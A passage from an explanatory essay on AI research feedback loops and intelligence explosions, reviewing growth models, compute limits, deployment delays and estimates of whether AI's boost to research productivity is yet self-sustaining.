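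The records also cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the specification that uses this number is meant to measure how companies substitute between such experiments and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make both wrong.

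Forethought's reply about more efficient experiments also depends on which specification is right. If small experiments reveal enough about large models, better algorithms let the same chips test more ideas. If experiments must stay close to the size of the best model, efficiency gains don't help, because they improve the best model and the experiments equally. AI could loosen this limit by becoming better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out of a reactor, but an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle. However, the system can succeed only if there is a way around.

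Training compute may be a limit too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues identified the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training produced all but a factor of about 2.6. If only that 2.6-fold gain would have been possible on fixed hardware, *r* would be about 0.1, using Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff. That estimate is probably too low, since researchers who couldn't use larger computers would have looked for other kinds of improvement, but past software progress may still have owed much to hardware.

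### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

The growth equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into tasks. It defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks AI can do. Greater skill at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it with less computing power as interchangeable.

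An explosion needs both to improve fast enough:

- *Efficiency without capability* leaves people doing the remaining tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly and no task can make up for another, research speeds up at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's middle estimate of how far tasks can substitute for each other, the limit is about 370-fold.
- *Capability without efficiency* spreads the same computing power over more tasks. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers alongside 1,000 people, the total never exceeds the work of 2,000, however many kinds of task AI learns.

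Tadepalli calculates one return factor for efficiency and another for capability. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of its growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

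The capability figure depends on the large assumptions that the lengths of METR's 96 software and research tasks represent AI research as a whole, and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It also depends on how well tasks substitute for each other, although it would still be about 1.35 if they couldn't substitute at all.

To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the return on capability was above 1 in 37%, only the return on efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question. People always keep some share of the tasks in the model, so it doesn't describe full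 automation.

### Delays and temporary takeoffs

In the basic growth equation, better software speeds up research at once, but in practice a company first has to train, test and deploy a new model. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) includes this delay. It also allows for improvements that are never used, for example because nobody has time to review them.

He defines a reproduction number like the one used in epidemiology. In the growth equation's notation, it is λ times the share of each gain that reaches the next system, divided by β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the number is 1.2 if the full gain reaches the next system, but only 0.96 if 80% of it does. Slow code review could therefore keep a loop below the threshold of 1 even when *r* appears to be above it.

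The delay limits the speed of growth but doesn't change the threshold. However much research happens in the meantime, a small gain can grow at most by a factor of the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, that allows at most 44% growth a year if a cycle takes half a year, and almost ninefold growth if it takes a month. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would lower the half-year cycle's limit only from 44% to 40%, even if the full wait were added to the cycle. A 90-day wait added in full would lower it to 28%.

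Burtsev also assumes that each approach to AI has a limited stock of improvements, which get harder to find as the stock runs out. In his scenarios, general AI is halfway to the limit and superintelligence is 80% of the way. The table shows what happens as the feedback from AI to research gets stronger. I calculated the highest reproduction numbers from his formula.

| Feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to general AI | Further years to superintelligence |
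|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different patterns, and set the scenario without feedback to reach general AI in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. The scenarios do show that feedback can matter without reaching the threshold, a reproduction number of 1. Weak feedback never comes close to it, yet brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With moderate feedback, the reproduction number exceeds 1 only briefly, and by a margin that would be hard to detect at the time. In every scenario, it falls towards zero near the limit, although a new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another takeoff.

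Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a takeoff could end early. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others. If code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, its speed can at most double, and after that the parts AI can't improve will limit further progress.

Sharing improvements between companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own AI and gains another 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This would be an industry-wide explosion, compatible with Hanson's view of how innovations spread.

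### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, one for each stage of the loop. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

1. *From research to software.* Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.
2. *From software to capability.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives a value of 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
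3. *From capability back to research.* This number, ε, is the proportional increase in research productivity for each additional point on the index.

The product is 1 × 6.5 × ε, so ε must be above about 0.15. That means a model one point better than the last has to make research about 15% more productive.

To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI barely helped researchers at the start of that period, and used Anthropic employees' estimate of a fourfold speed-up for the end. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The product is about 0.56, a little over half the value required for the loop.

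They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a twelvefold gain, which looks like enough, since reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would take an elevenfold or twelvefold gain. But the staff had better models than Opus 4.8 by then, which spreads the gain over more points, and METR gave the polls little weight. METR's own estimate, that AI had raised Anthropic's overall pace by a factor of about 1.8, suggests a value below 9% a point.

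The loop appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop's strength could therefore have risen above the threshold recently, even if its average since early 2025 is below it.

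The calculation also holds computing power and data fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and these feedback loops add to the software loop. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the others would have to supply the remaining 0.44 to reach 1. They are slower because data centres take time to build, but an acceleration that takes years could still be self-sustaining.

### The measurement that matters most

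The least certain starting input in this calculation is the growth rate of software efficiency. The table shows the results of the same method for other published rates, with research inputs still tripling each year. The comparison value for ε is 0.09.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return from research to software | Value of ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
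| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.07 |

A recent estimate puts growth at tenfold for all AI software, not just the first stage of training. At that rate the present loop would already sustain itself, so the finding that it doesn't is only as reliable as the threefold figure. However, research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement for a self-sustaining loop.

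Tadepalli also concludes that the rate of efficiency progress is what to measure. Learning its true value would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in 85% of the model runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in almost none of those in the slowest fifth.

AI companies could supply much of this information. They know how much compute they used to train each model since 2024, and how much it costs to match an older model's performance with a newer one, but outsiders have to infer both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute each team gets, to separate the effects of the two. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
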